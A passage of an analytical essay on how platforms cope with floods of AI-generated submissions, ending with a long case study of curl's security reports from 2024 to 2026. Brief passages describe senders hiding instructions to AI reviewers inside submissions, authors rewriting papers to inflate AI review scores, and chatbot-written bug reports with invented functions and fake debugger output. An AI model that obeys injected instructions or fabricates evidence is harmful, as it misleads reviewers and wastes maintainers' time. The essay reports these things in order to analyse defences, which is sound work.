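| Deezer | Leaves out all fully generated tracks | Pays, and has not decided whether to stop | Pays nothing and deletes the generated tracks involved |
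| Tidal | Labels wholly generated tracks | Pays nothing for wholly generated tracks | Removes generated tracks linked to fraud |

Spotify's "AI Persona" badge marks artist profiles that do not represent a real person. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the badge is about the artist's public identity, "not about how the music was made". A real person who releases generated songs under her own name can therefore avoid the badge.

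Tidal stopped paying royalties on AI-generated music on 29 June 2026, when it published its policy. It acknowledged a dispute over whether music from properly licensed models should earn royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. The case for paying is that subscribers' money should go to the music they choose to hear. But Deezer's figures suggest that many listeners don't know their playlists contain generated music. Labelling the music first and paying for the plays that remain would respect listeners' choices better than paying for unlabelled tracks or paying nothing.

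If a platform refuses to pay for tracks it labels as machine-generated, a musician whose work is wrongly labelled loses income as well as listeners. Deezer estimates that it wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000, which would be fewer than nine of the roughly 90,000 human-made tracks it receives each day.

### Did the flood shrink?

Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*). That is about 205,000 a day, almost twice the number of new tracks that all services received each day, so the total probably includes older music or duplicates. Coverage of Spotify's October 2026 statement repeated the 75 million figure, which is probably not a new count. The new figure in that statement was more than 50 million tracks removed from recommendations in 2026.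 Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, notes that Spotify has not deleted all of these and still pays for legitimate plays of AI music.

Spotify says it relies on several signals, including listener feedback, upload patterns and outside detection tools. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026) quotes Spotify's warning that detecting AI "will only get harder as generative AI evolves".

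These measures have not reduced the number of uploads. The data firm Luminate counted 99,000 new tracks a day in 2024 and 106,000 in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide. The major record companies' share fell from 8 to 3.8 percent, so deliveries from everyone else, the uploaders a threshold ought to discourage, rose by about 12 percent. However, 2024 is not a true baseline, because Spotify's rule already applied for nine months of that year, and uploads might have grown faster without it. Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal Music, credits payment models of this kind with stemming the rise of slop, but the upload counts don't support that claim.

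One likely reason mass uploads continue after a service cuts the reward is that a distributor sends each release to many services at once. If Tidal or Deezer stops paying, the uploader loses a small part of the expected income and saves nothing by leaving that service out. Uploads of generated tracks to Deezer grew ninefold while it was keeping such tracks out of recommendations.

Cutting payouts also does little to deter the many uploaders who already earn almost nothing. Almost half of the 253 million tracks on streaming services at the end of 2025 had fewer than ten plays that year, worth at most four cents per track. People decide by what they expect to earn, and someone who has watched a video about easy money from AI songs may expect far more than that.

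### YouTube's rule on mass-produced video

YouTube can stop paying a whole channel for mass-producing videos. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious" content rule the "inauthentic" content rule and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. Creators may still use AI. A channel that breaks the rule can lose its place in the Partner Programme, through which YouTube shares advertising income, even if its videos stay online.

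Losing a channel should deter people more than losing the income from one video. To join the programme and share in advertising, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days. Someone who loses a channel has to build that audience again before earning anything. The $5 account in the bounty example works the same way, but a channel is much harder to replace.

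It is hard to decide what counts as mass-produced. A teacher who makes 300 short lessons from one template resembles a content farm in many ways, while an operator with 20 channels may keep each one from looking repetitive. YouTube could test its rule against paying for mass-produced content by publishing how many channels lost payment, how many won their appeals, and how many rejected operators came back with new channels.

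### Bug bounties

Bug bounties pay much more per item than streaming, and several programmes changed their terms in early 2026. curl ended its bounty in January. Node.js, the JavaScript system, kept taking reports through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations. But it began to require that researchers have a minimum "Signal", HackerOne's score for the quality of their past reports. The project's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that low-quality reports had been increasing for years and, over the winter holidays, exceeded what its security team could handle.

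From 19 February, researchers without a score could no longer report through HackerOne and had to contact the team on Slack. A score makes an account worth protecting, because each bad report puts future earnings at risk. Node.js later paused its bounty too, citing a loss of funding in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Any fall in junk reports after that would be hard to attribute to the end of payments, because the score requirement had taken effect only shortly before.

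The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne, which runs the programme, said that AI-assisted research was increasing the number of flaws found and had upset the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Software companies had funded the programme since 2012 to reward people who found flaws in widely used open-source software, and it had paid out more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*. It spent 80 percent of the money on finding flaws and 20 percent on fixing them.

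A flood of valid reports needs a different remedy from a flood of junk. If AI makes flaws easy to find, a programme that pays mostly for finding them spends most of its money on what is already plentiful. Reversing the 80/20 split would direct most of the money to fixes, which are scarcer, though maintainers would still have to review them, and AI can write fixes too.

Other programmes filtered reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes stricter vetting and AI tools that check whether a reported flaw is real. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that higher-quality AI-assisted reports were also increasing, and warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that projects have options short of ending bounties, but according to the article, these may be harder for open-source projects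 to use because they have few resources and value openness.

### Rewards a platform cannot cut

Ending payments does not affect the many submitters who are not after money, such as a student who wants a merged pull request to show recruiters or a researcher who wants another paper on a CV. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh said he was running a social experiment.

A platform can sometimes reduce the reward for mass submission. Since 2007 Wikipedia has marked its external links so that search engines need not count them, which makes planting a link there less valuable to advertisers. But the links still bring visitors, and spammers still add them. A code project has even less control over the reward, because merged changes appear on the contributor's GitHub profile. It could refuse to merge trivial changes, but a maintainer would still have to read each change to know whether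 it is trivial.

Platforms may also have little reason to cut rewards sharply. Spotify pays royalties from a shared pool, so other musicians bear most of the cost of junk tracks. ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that the company is expanding its own AI products at the same time. Distributors that charge uploaders a yearly fee earn the same whether or not anyone listens. YouTube's terms let it show advertisements on channels outside the Partner Programme and keep all the income, so it may still earn money from a content farm's videos after refusing to pay the farm.

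## Checking more submissions with the same people

Platforms still have to check whatever gets past the bans, caps, gates and smaller rewards, so they also try to spend less time on each check. They can test a submission before anyone reads it, make the sender prove its claims, have reviewers read the most promising submissions first or give reviewers an AI's opinion. They can also find more reviewers.

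In the running example, 25 of the 500 submissions each week are good. Checking a good one takes an hour, and checking a bad one takes 20 minutes. Suppose automatic tests reject 200 bad submissions and, by mistake, one good one. Requiring proof then removes 175 more bad ones and three good ones whose senders can't supply it. Software ranks the remaining 121, and reviewers read the top 75.

| Steps in use | Good submissions read | Bad submissions read | Reviewer time per week | Reviewer time per good item |
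|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 475 | 183 hours | 440 minutes |
| Automatic tests | 24 | 275 | 116 hours | 289 minutes |
| Tests and proof | 21 | 100 | 54 hours | 155 minutes |
| Tests, proof and ranking | 19 | 56 | 38 hours | 119 minutes |

The work now fits within the reviewers' 50 hours. The first two steps save most of the time but permanently lose four good submissions. Ranking leaves two others at the bottom, and these are delayed rather than lost if someone eventually reads that far.

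### Tests before anyone looks

Code projects routinely use software to build and test proposed changes, and curl relies heavily on such tests. GitHub is considering a simpler check that would refuse pull requests not linked to an issue. Scientific conferences have less that software can test. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI to find formatting errors and invented references, because a person can quickly confirm what it finds.

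Unreliable tests sometimes fail good work. This hurts the sender, but she can see which test failed and fix the change or dispute the result. When a bad change passes, the maintainers lose time, or the fault reaches users if nobody notices it.

Running a stranger's code is also dangerous. *Agents vs. agents*, from the search and security software company Elastic, describes running it on a temporary machine that holds no useful passwords and shuts down after 30 minutes. A volunteer project would need something similar.

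### Making the sender prove it

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that a well-written security report used to be a fair sign of careful analysis. Now anyone can generate one, so Intigriti, which runs bug bounties for other companies, requires a working proof of concept, a program or list of steps that reproduces the flaw. The equivalent for a code fix is a test that fails before the change and passes after it, and for a paper or an answer it is references that a reader can open.

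The best evidence for demanding proof comes from the Linux kernel, where an AI system called Sashiko reviews proposed changes and emails its findings to developers. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21.2 percent of these emails get a reply and that maintainers confirm 9.3 percent of the reviews. The researchers built a system that tries to write a proof-of-concept program for each finding. One agent writes the program and another adjusts the kernel and the virtual machine it runs on, both following steps learned from old bugs in the same part of the kernel. Given 100 recent reviews, the system produced proofs for 49, and maintainers confirmed 34 of those.

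Part of that improvement comes from selection, since a false finding rarely leads to a working proof. But even if the other 51 findings were all worthless, 34 confirmed out of 100 is more than three times the usual rate. The comparison could still make the system look better than it is if the 100 reviews were more promising than average, or if maintainers answer researchers more readily than they answer a bot.

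Strictly requiring proof would also screen out reports of real bugs. On two sets of known kernel bugs, the system produced proofs for 68 and 60 percent, so 32 and 40 percent would have failed the test. Bugs that depend on exact timing or unusual equipment are especially hard to reproduce. Honest reporters would have to spend more time on these or give up, leaving users with the flaws.

A proof also doesn't settle whether the behaviour is a flaw. When Elastic tries to reproduce a report, it succeeds about half the time. When it fails, the sender has often tested an old version, or the software is working as intended.

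### Sorting the queue

Removing duplicates is the easiest way to shorten a queue. The maintainer who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland gets 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all written by AI, plus usually three to five duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in May 2026 that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". He said keeping them on private lists makes duplication worse because reporters can't see each other's work. curl has also moved to handling reports in public.

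Software can also rank reports by how likely they are to matter. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) tested this on reports that code-analysis software had produced about Node.js packages. A person following a language model's ranking would find 90 percent of the exploitable flaws in 74 checks, compared with an expected 107 in random order. The remaining flaws would be near the bottom of the list, where a team might never reach them.

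Language models are worse at recognising bad reports than good ones. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested several models on 9,942 published bug bounty reports and found that they had high overall accuracy but tended to accept invalid reports. Only 1,400 of the reports were invalid, so a program that accepted everything would have been right 86 percent of the time. In a flood, where most reports are bad, the same tendency would make a model far less useful.

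A ranking can also reward exaggeration. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) had eight models score the severity of 240 reports for which the company and the researcher had already agreed on a score. The models' errors were systematic rather than random. If a model takes dramatic wording at face value, it moves exaggerated reports ahead of careful ones, and honest researchers wait longer.

### AI review with a person deciding

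Elastic received more than 1,390 bug reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. It estimates that each report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes to review, which would add up to 27 to 53 hours a week. In its system, Claude assesses each report in eight stages, and a second agent then reviews the report independently before seeing the first agent's conclusions. A person makes the final decision.

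Elastic says the system agreed with staff on 85 percent of 764 past reports, at a typical cost of about $2 a report. But the company repeatedly adjusted the system's rules against its archive of some 3,300 reports, which may well include the 764. High agreement is also easy to reach when most reports are bad. If staff had rejected 70 percent, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70 percent of the time. In a sample of 300, staff had rejected about a third of the reports that the system would have accepted.

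Elastic expects engineers to decide in minutes using the analysis, but it has not published a measurement of the time saved. HackerOne also screens reports before they reach Elastic's system, so Elastic's figures would exclude any good reports stopped there. Splunk, another software company, tries to avoid losing good reports in its own system by requiring positive proof before it calls a report false or a duplicate, and it leaves cases with conflicting evidence open.

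#### Linux

In the Linux kernel, AI review mostly adds checks that nobody was making. *Learning From Developers* (2026) sampled 100 discussions from each of ten years and found that more than half of the proposed changes never got a reply. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced a system that reviews every change sent to the main mailing list. In a test on 1,000 recent bugs, it found 53 percent, according to *The Sashiko patch-review system*. The test included only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so their score was zero by design, and the 53 percent figure doesn't account for false alarms.

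The maintainers argue about false alarms. Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko's review mandatory for changes to memory management and put its hit rate at about 60 percent. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this figure counts reviews with at least one real bug, so the share of individual comments that are right is lower. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee, extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, a little over two each. If every review made two comments, each independently right or wrong, a 60 percent hit rate would mean that 37 percent of comments were right.

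The analysis also found that about a fifth of the reviews described older bugs in the surrounding code. These bugs may be real, but the person who sent the change has to deal with somebody else's mistake. Another maintainer, Kozlowski (2026), objected in *Stop false review statements* when the bot issued the formal statement by which a reviewer vouches for a change, because only a human can do that. Torvalds has sided with the tool's supporters and said that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*).

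#### A conference with 22,977 AI reviews

AAAI, the AI conference, ran the largest test of AI in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for the 2026 meeting got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system assessed the story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, then criticised and revised its own draft, but gave no scores. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper.

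Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses about individual reviews. Of those who rated AI reviews, 53.9 percent found them useful and 20.2 percent did not. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was for spotting technical errors, at 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2. But 49.4 percent of committee members thought the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught. The people who ran the pilot also ran the survey, and people with strong feelings were more likely to answer.

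The pilot wasn't designed to save reviewers time, and respondents complained that the AI reviews were long and dwelt on minor issues. Only 13.8 percent of committee members said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

Other evidence suggests that AI scores can't yet replace human ones. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, that had received at least one human review and one review that a detector classed as AI-generated. The average human score would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average AI score.

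Few studies have measured the time saved. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened code reviews by 23 percent. Engineers who know each other's work may well save more time with such a tool than volunteers reading strangers' code.

### More reviewers

AAAI also recruited more than 28,000 committee members for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. Biswas and colleagues warn that wider recruiting brings in less experienced reviewers, whose mistakes hurt authors. In the running example, checking everything by hand would take 133 more hours a week than the reviewers have, or more than three full-time jobs. The tests and the demand for proof cut that gap to about four hours, which one extra volunteer could fill.

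But volunteers are hard to keep. A reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code, where Morton wanted to use Sashiko, stepped down because of a shortage of people and the time wasted on AI slop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

### Why code is easier to check

Reviewers can test a bug report, unlike a short story, by following its steps to see whether the program crashes. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the report is. The sender can run the same test before submitting, and two reviewers who run it should get the same result.

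| Submission | What software can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Whether the steps make the program fail | Whether the failure matters |
| Code change | Whether it builds and passes the tests | Whether the project wants it and can maintain it |
| Paper | Whether the references exist and some of the calculations are right | Whether the argument holds and the result is new and important |
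| Answer to a question | Whether any code in it runs | Whether it answers what the person asked |
| Story or song | Length, format and copying | Whether it is any good |

AAAI's system fit this pattern. The researchers had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers, and the system found 76 percent of those affecting correctness but only 45 percent of those affecting significance. Respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly.

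Bug trackers can therefore handle far more submissions than fiction magazines, provided they can pay to run the tests. Code changes fall in between, because the "correct" changes Lamb complained about, which solve a problem nobody has, would pass every test. Fiction editors have one advantage, which is that they can often stop reading a dull story after a page, while a maintainer can't safely dismiss a plausible security report without investigating it. But Clarke's experience suggests this advantage shrinks as generated stories improve.

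### Writing for the machine

People who know that software will read their submissions can write them to score well. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 conference papers based on the AI reviews the papers had received, without running new experiments. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of ten. Most changes were to style, and the more substantial ones often added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

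A supporter of AI review could point out that human reviewers are unreliable too. In an experiment at NeurIPS, another AI conference, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors vary from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas AI reviewers resemble one another, so the same trick works on many of them. Newer models may be harder to fool than those in the study, but authors can use them too.

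Senders can also hide instructions to the AI in a submission. Elastic limits the damage by not letting its agent close reports or message anyone, so a successful trick only puts a wrong note in front of a person. Reproducing the reported bug is a better defence where possible, because the wording of a report doesn't affect whether the program crashes.

### Reviewers who stop reading

A human decision adds little if the human only approves what the software wrote. A detector classed 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) noted that reviewers there were unpaid and had two weeks to assess five papers. In code review, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a company where AI review largely replaced human review after the company ordered its developers to double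 their output with AI.

Rules alone don't stop reviewers from using AI. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that 795 reviews at the 2026 conference, about 1 percent of the total, came from people who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway. The organisers caught them by planting random phrases in the papers, which turned up in reviews copied from a chatbot. This method finds only the most careless cases, so the true number is probably higher.

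A better approach is to have people write their own review first and then give them AI feedback on it. A randomised experiment at ICLR 2025 did this for more than 20,000 reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that 26.6 percent of reviewers revised their text, and that researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones clearer and more informative. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, so the feedback improved quality but didn't save time.

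NeurIPS is running a more direct test in 2026, randomly assigning reviewers to work without a language model, with free use of one, or with guided use. For code, Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies of whether AI-written changes make reviewers tired or too trusting. Until such studies exist, an operator can slip a few submissions with known faults into the queue and count how many get through.

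### Who pays for the machines

At $2 each, checking 500 submissions a week would cost $52,000 a year. A company saves money if each check replaces an hour of an engineer's time, but a volunteer project has no wages to save and would have to raise the money. Sponsors have covered the best-known cases so far. OpenAI donated the computing for AAAI's pilot, and Google pays for Sashiko. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developers also secured a budget to use Meta's models, and that they run several models on each change to filter out invented findings. Projects that come to depend on sponsors will be in trouble if the support stops.

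Alternatively, senders can do the checking. Before the 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors feedback on their papers from a Google AI tool, which responded within about 30 minutes. It covered about 4,500 papers, and reviewers never saw the results, so a wrong comment could mislead only the author who had asked for it. Code projects could ask senders to run an AI review and fix the problems it finds before opening a pull request. At $2 per review, a student would pay little to check one patch, while an account sending 500 patches would pay $1,000. However, a dishonest sender could skip the review and claim to have run it.

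## One project through every stage: curl's security reports, 2024 to 2026

curl is a free program and code library for moving data across the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it, and its developers estimate that up to 30 billion copies are in use. Between 2024 and 2026, they tried most of the remedies that platforms use against floods of submissions. Over the same period, the flood of security reports they received changed from worthless reports to valid ones.

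Most of the figures come from the blog (daniel.haxx.se) and weekly newsletter (*Daniel's week*) of Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it. He is an interested party, but the project publishes its security reports after closing them, so outsiders can check much of what he writes.

### Who reads the reports

In 2025 the security team had seven members: Stenberg, Max Dymond, Stefan Eissing, Dan Fandrich, James Fuller, Daniel Gustafsson and Viktor Szakats. No company or foundation owns curl, and team membership is unpaid, though some members earn a living from curl support contracts. Gustafsson stepped down in October 2026, and *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026) introduces the remaining six.

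daniel.haxx.se's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how the team handled a report at that time. It arrived privately through HackerOne, and someone usually replied within an hour. Several members then worked out whether the claim was true, which took anything from hours to days. Most reports led nowhere. Some described an ordinary bug, which the team moved to curl's public bug tracker. For a real security flaw, the team agreed a severity with the reporter (low, medium, high or critical), wrote a fix and an advisory, and gave the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. It published all this with the next release, normally within eight weeks.

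Each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues had about three hours a week for it, so a single bad report could use up all the time a volunteer had for curl that week.

### The valid share collapses

curl had paid for reports of real flaws since April 2019, from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By January 2024 it had received 415 reports. The team confirmed 64 of them as security flaws and found ordinary bugs in another 77. The remaining two thirds were neither, but Stenberg had never considered them much of a problem, because people who sent rubbish in the hope of a reward usually sent rubbish that was easy to recognise.

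Chatbots changed that. On 28 December 2023, a user with a decent HackerOne reputation reported a memory error in curl's code for WebSocket, a way of keeping a connection open between a browser and a server. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times within 19 minutes and did not find the error. He questioned the user, who replied with invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon.

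In May 2025, someone submitted a report describing an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, with a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg admitted in a talk that he had wasted far too much time on the report (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

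By July 2025 only about 5 percent of the year's reports had identified real flaws, compared with somewhat more than 15 percent in earlier years. The AI slop that Stenberg could recognise does not explain the drop. He put it at about 20 percent of the year's reports, and removing all of it, without losing any valid reports, would have raised the valid share only to about 6 percent. Most of the invalid reports appeared to be written by people, though Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of those people too.

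### Declarations, bans and shaming

curl tried disclosure first. Stenberg added a field to the report form in which people had to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four people did so, and then everyone stopped admitting it. The incentives were even worse than on Steam, since a reporter who hid AI use risked only an account, and admitting to it invited a closer look at a claim worth up to $10,000.

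Stenberg also banned people who sent slop, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, which matters to professionals but hardly at all to new users. Stenberg told his audience that public ridicule worked to some degree, but not enough to stop the reports.

Meanwhile, AI tools were also finding real flaws in curl. Two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, scanned its code with AI-based tools and sent the team 809 possible problems. About 15 percent, or roughly 120, were real and needed fixing, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 17, 2025. *Daniel's week* of December 13, 2025 mentioned that people had used AI tools to find all three of the flaws then awaiting publication. A ban on AI use would have excluded these findings along with the low-quality reports.

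### The end of the bounty

Stenberg announced in January 2026 that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of the month. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. He blamed slop, worse reports from humans and a growing number of people who argued that their findings were important but would not help fix them. He rejected a submission fee because international payments and refunds would create work and the fee would keep out some people with real findings.

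According to a comparison HackerOne had supplied, curl's reports had risen sharply over the previous four quarters, while those of bounty-paying open-source projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the reason for curl's trouble.

The comparison doesn't support Stenberg well, because the other projects also paid bounties. Something else must explain why people chose curl, perhaps its fame or the attention his complaints attracted. The chart also counted reports regardless of quality, and Node.js said soon afterwards that its own low-quality reports had been growing for years. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member described a 600 percent rise in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty. So a bounty was neither enough to cause a flood nor necessary for one, though it may have made curl's worse.

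### A month on GitHub

curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub the same day it ended the bounty, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. In early February 2026, Stenberg thought that ending the bounty might make little difference. By February 12 the number of reports had fallen, though Stenberg noted in that day's *Daniel's week* that slop had already reached the new inbox. curl received eight reports that month, one of which described a real flaw. It had been receiving three or four a week in September 2025, and as many as nine in one week of December.

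GitHub did not suit the team because it emailed the full text of each private report, which is not secure, and offered no way to publish rejected reports, label slop or discuss a case without the reporter seeing it. curl announced its return to HackerOne on 25 February, still without a bounty. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026 that new reports arrived at once, as if people had been waiting for the inbox to reopen.

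Much of February's drop therefore came from the move to a new submission form. People who had not bothered to find the new form came back to the old one, even though reports there no longer earned money.

### The turn in spring 2026

daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, reports that slop was no longer a problem in the reports that came through HackerOne from March. The team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of them as security flaws, at least as high a rate as before AI. A much larger share than before described real bugs that were not security flaws. Volume was about double that of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Almost every report showed signs of AI use.

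When a reader asked Stenberg why the quality of the reports had changed so suddenly, he replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That is true of March, but curl had stopped paying for reports only weeks earlier, so the end of the bounty is another possible explanation.

In 2025, curl received about 3.5 reports a week, of which 5 percent were valid, so it confirmed roughly one flaw every six weeks. In spring 2026 it received seven a week, of which 15.5 percent were valid, and confirmed about one flaw a week. Ending a reward can discourage bad reports but can't produce more valid ones, so better tools, or better use of them, must account for the increase. The scans by ZeroPath and Aisle suggest that experts had good tools by autumn 2025, and far more people seem to have had them a few months later.

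The end of the rewards may still explain some of the disappearance of slop, since people who invented flaws for money lost their reason to do so. But useless reports were more common than the word "gone" suggests. About 43 percent of curl's reports in 2026 described plain bugs and 15.5 percent were confirmed as flaws, which leaves around 41 percent that were neither. At seven reports a week, that is about three useless ones. The 2025 figure would also be nearly three a week if plain bugs made up a fifth of reports, as they had before 2024. The useless reports seem to have changed in kind more than in number. They tended to be complaints about behaviour that curl's manual already describes, rather than claims about invented functions.

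#### Other projects

Other projects' experience helps separate the two explanations, because curl's decision about money could hardly have affected the reports they received. In April Stenberg asked people on the social network Mastodon whether they saw the same trend. Members of 27 other projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, git, Python and Ruby. He called the poll unscientific, and people who saw no change had little reason to answer. Still, the wave of 2026 apparently reached projects that had escaped the low-quality reports of 2025, since Ruby's reports had not risen in HackerOne's comparison.

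Counts of fixed flaws support the same conclusion. The slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) list 271 flaws fixed in Firefox in spring 2026, 127 in Chrome (up from 30), and several serious ones in the Linux kernel. These counts are weaker evidence about submissions. One of Stenberg's correspondents attributed the Firefox figure to Mythos, an Anthropic model, which would make it largely the result of a deliberate scan. The figure shows that the tools find real flaws, but it is little evidence of what strangers were sending to Firefox.

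The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards for years, was still offering money when a surge of valid findings led it to pause in March. Better tools therefore look like the main cause of the change. The end of curl's bounty seems to have had a smaller effect, which can't be measured from curl's data.

### Why the team cannot ignore valid reports

An invented report wastes only a maintainer's time, but ignoring a true one leaves open a flaw that somebody else can also find, perhaps with the same tool. When people told Stenberg to "ignore the slop", he replied in a 2026 post of that name that leaving real flaws open because AI found them would betray curl's users. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, so refusing machine-generated reports would now mean refusing every report.

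He also has commercial reasons, since some of the maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. The CVE catalogue's rules limit him too. If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real flaw, the reporter can appeal, and somebody else may issue one.

One such appeal took more than four months. The bug concerned web addresses whose host name begins with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. An attacker could use it only if several unlikely conditions held. curl had fixed the bug in December 2025 and judged it too minor for a CVE number. The reporter appealed in February to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the catalogue. MITRE asked Stenberg for his reasons in February, May and June, received much the same answer each time, and agreed with him on 24 June. If a project had to defend its decision this way for every minor flaw it rejected, accepting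 them would be less work.

The pressure grew through the spring. In May Mythos scanned curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one. AISLE (2026), the company whose scanner curl had used the previous autumn, says that Stenberg's post about this prompted a wave of research and many more reports. AISLE sells a competing product, but a public remark that a famous model had found only one flaw would plausibly have tempted others to try. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure* (2026). Stenberg's wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. The June release fixed 18 flaws, then a record.

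### A month without reports

curl then closed the door for the whole of July, as Clarkesworld had done in 2023. The HackerOne form stopped accepting reports until 3 August, and the team ignored those sent by email. Stenberg called it the "summer of bliss". Paying customers kept their normal support.

Stenberg (2026) wrote when the pause ended that the team had felt relief within days and gone back to reviewing features and polishing documentation. One person sent a report to his private address, and he ignored it. The catalogue's rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, and curl had accepted the risk of breaking them, but no such case arose. Nobody bought a support contract to get around the pause. Stenberg concluded that companies using curl were not worried, but they may also not have noticed the pause.

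Stenberg had expected a pile of saved-up reports in August, but reports came slowly for weeks, and no new flaws were confirmed in the week before his *Daniel's week* of August 23, 2026. The next wave arrived in September. By September 13 he had cleared the inbox, with 13 flaws confirmed, but half a dozen new reports had already come in.

The pause is good evidence that a small team can stop for a month and recover, but it does not show that stopping is safe. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanning tool to find and report a high-severity flaw in curl's HTTP/2 uploads, the third of that severity since 2021. A malicious server could have used it to run its own code on the user's machine, though only under conditions that the curl team considers extremely hard to meet. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If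 the report had come on 1 July, the team would not have read it until August.

### Handling minor flaws in public

That release fixed 24 flaws, a record for a single release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026. The team also applied 55 patches to three older versions of curl that it still maintains. The team still has to fix a flaw after confirming it, so a higher share of valid reports means more work per report.

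Within days, reports were arriving at about ten a day. On 20 October the team decided that, from the 26th, people should report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, and that HackerOne would take only high and critical ones. More than 90 percent of reports in recent years had fallen below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that strangers will do some of the work by judging reports, proposing fixes and looking for related mistakes before a release instead of after it. He doesn't claim that the change reduces the work per report.

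The main risk is that attackers can read about a flaw up to eight weeks before users can install a fix. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because curl already put its fixes for minor flaws in the public code before each release, without mentioning security. Attackers who studied every change could have worked out some of the flaws, but now they can just read about them. Stenberg accepts the risk as unfortunate but unavoidable.

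Someone might also publish a serious flaw, thinking it is minor. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters practically never understate their findings. That was certainly true when a higher severity rating brought a bigger reward. It still seems true of AI tools, which tend to rate flaws too highly, but one understated report could do more damage than hundreds of exaggerated ones.

When the team decides that a reported flaw is only a bug, it can relabel the issue for volunteers to fix. The first results are encouraging. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 records that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and that five newcomers had each reached ten changes. He credited this partly to the larger supply of public issues and partly to AI tools. Reviewing the newcomers' changes takes more of his time, but he thinks it is worth it.

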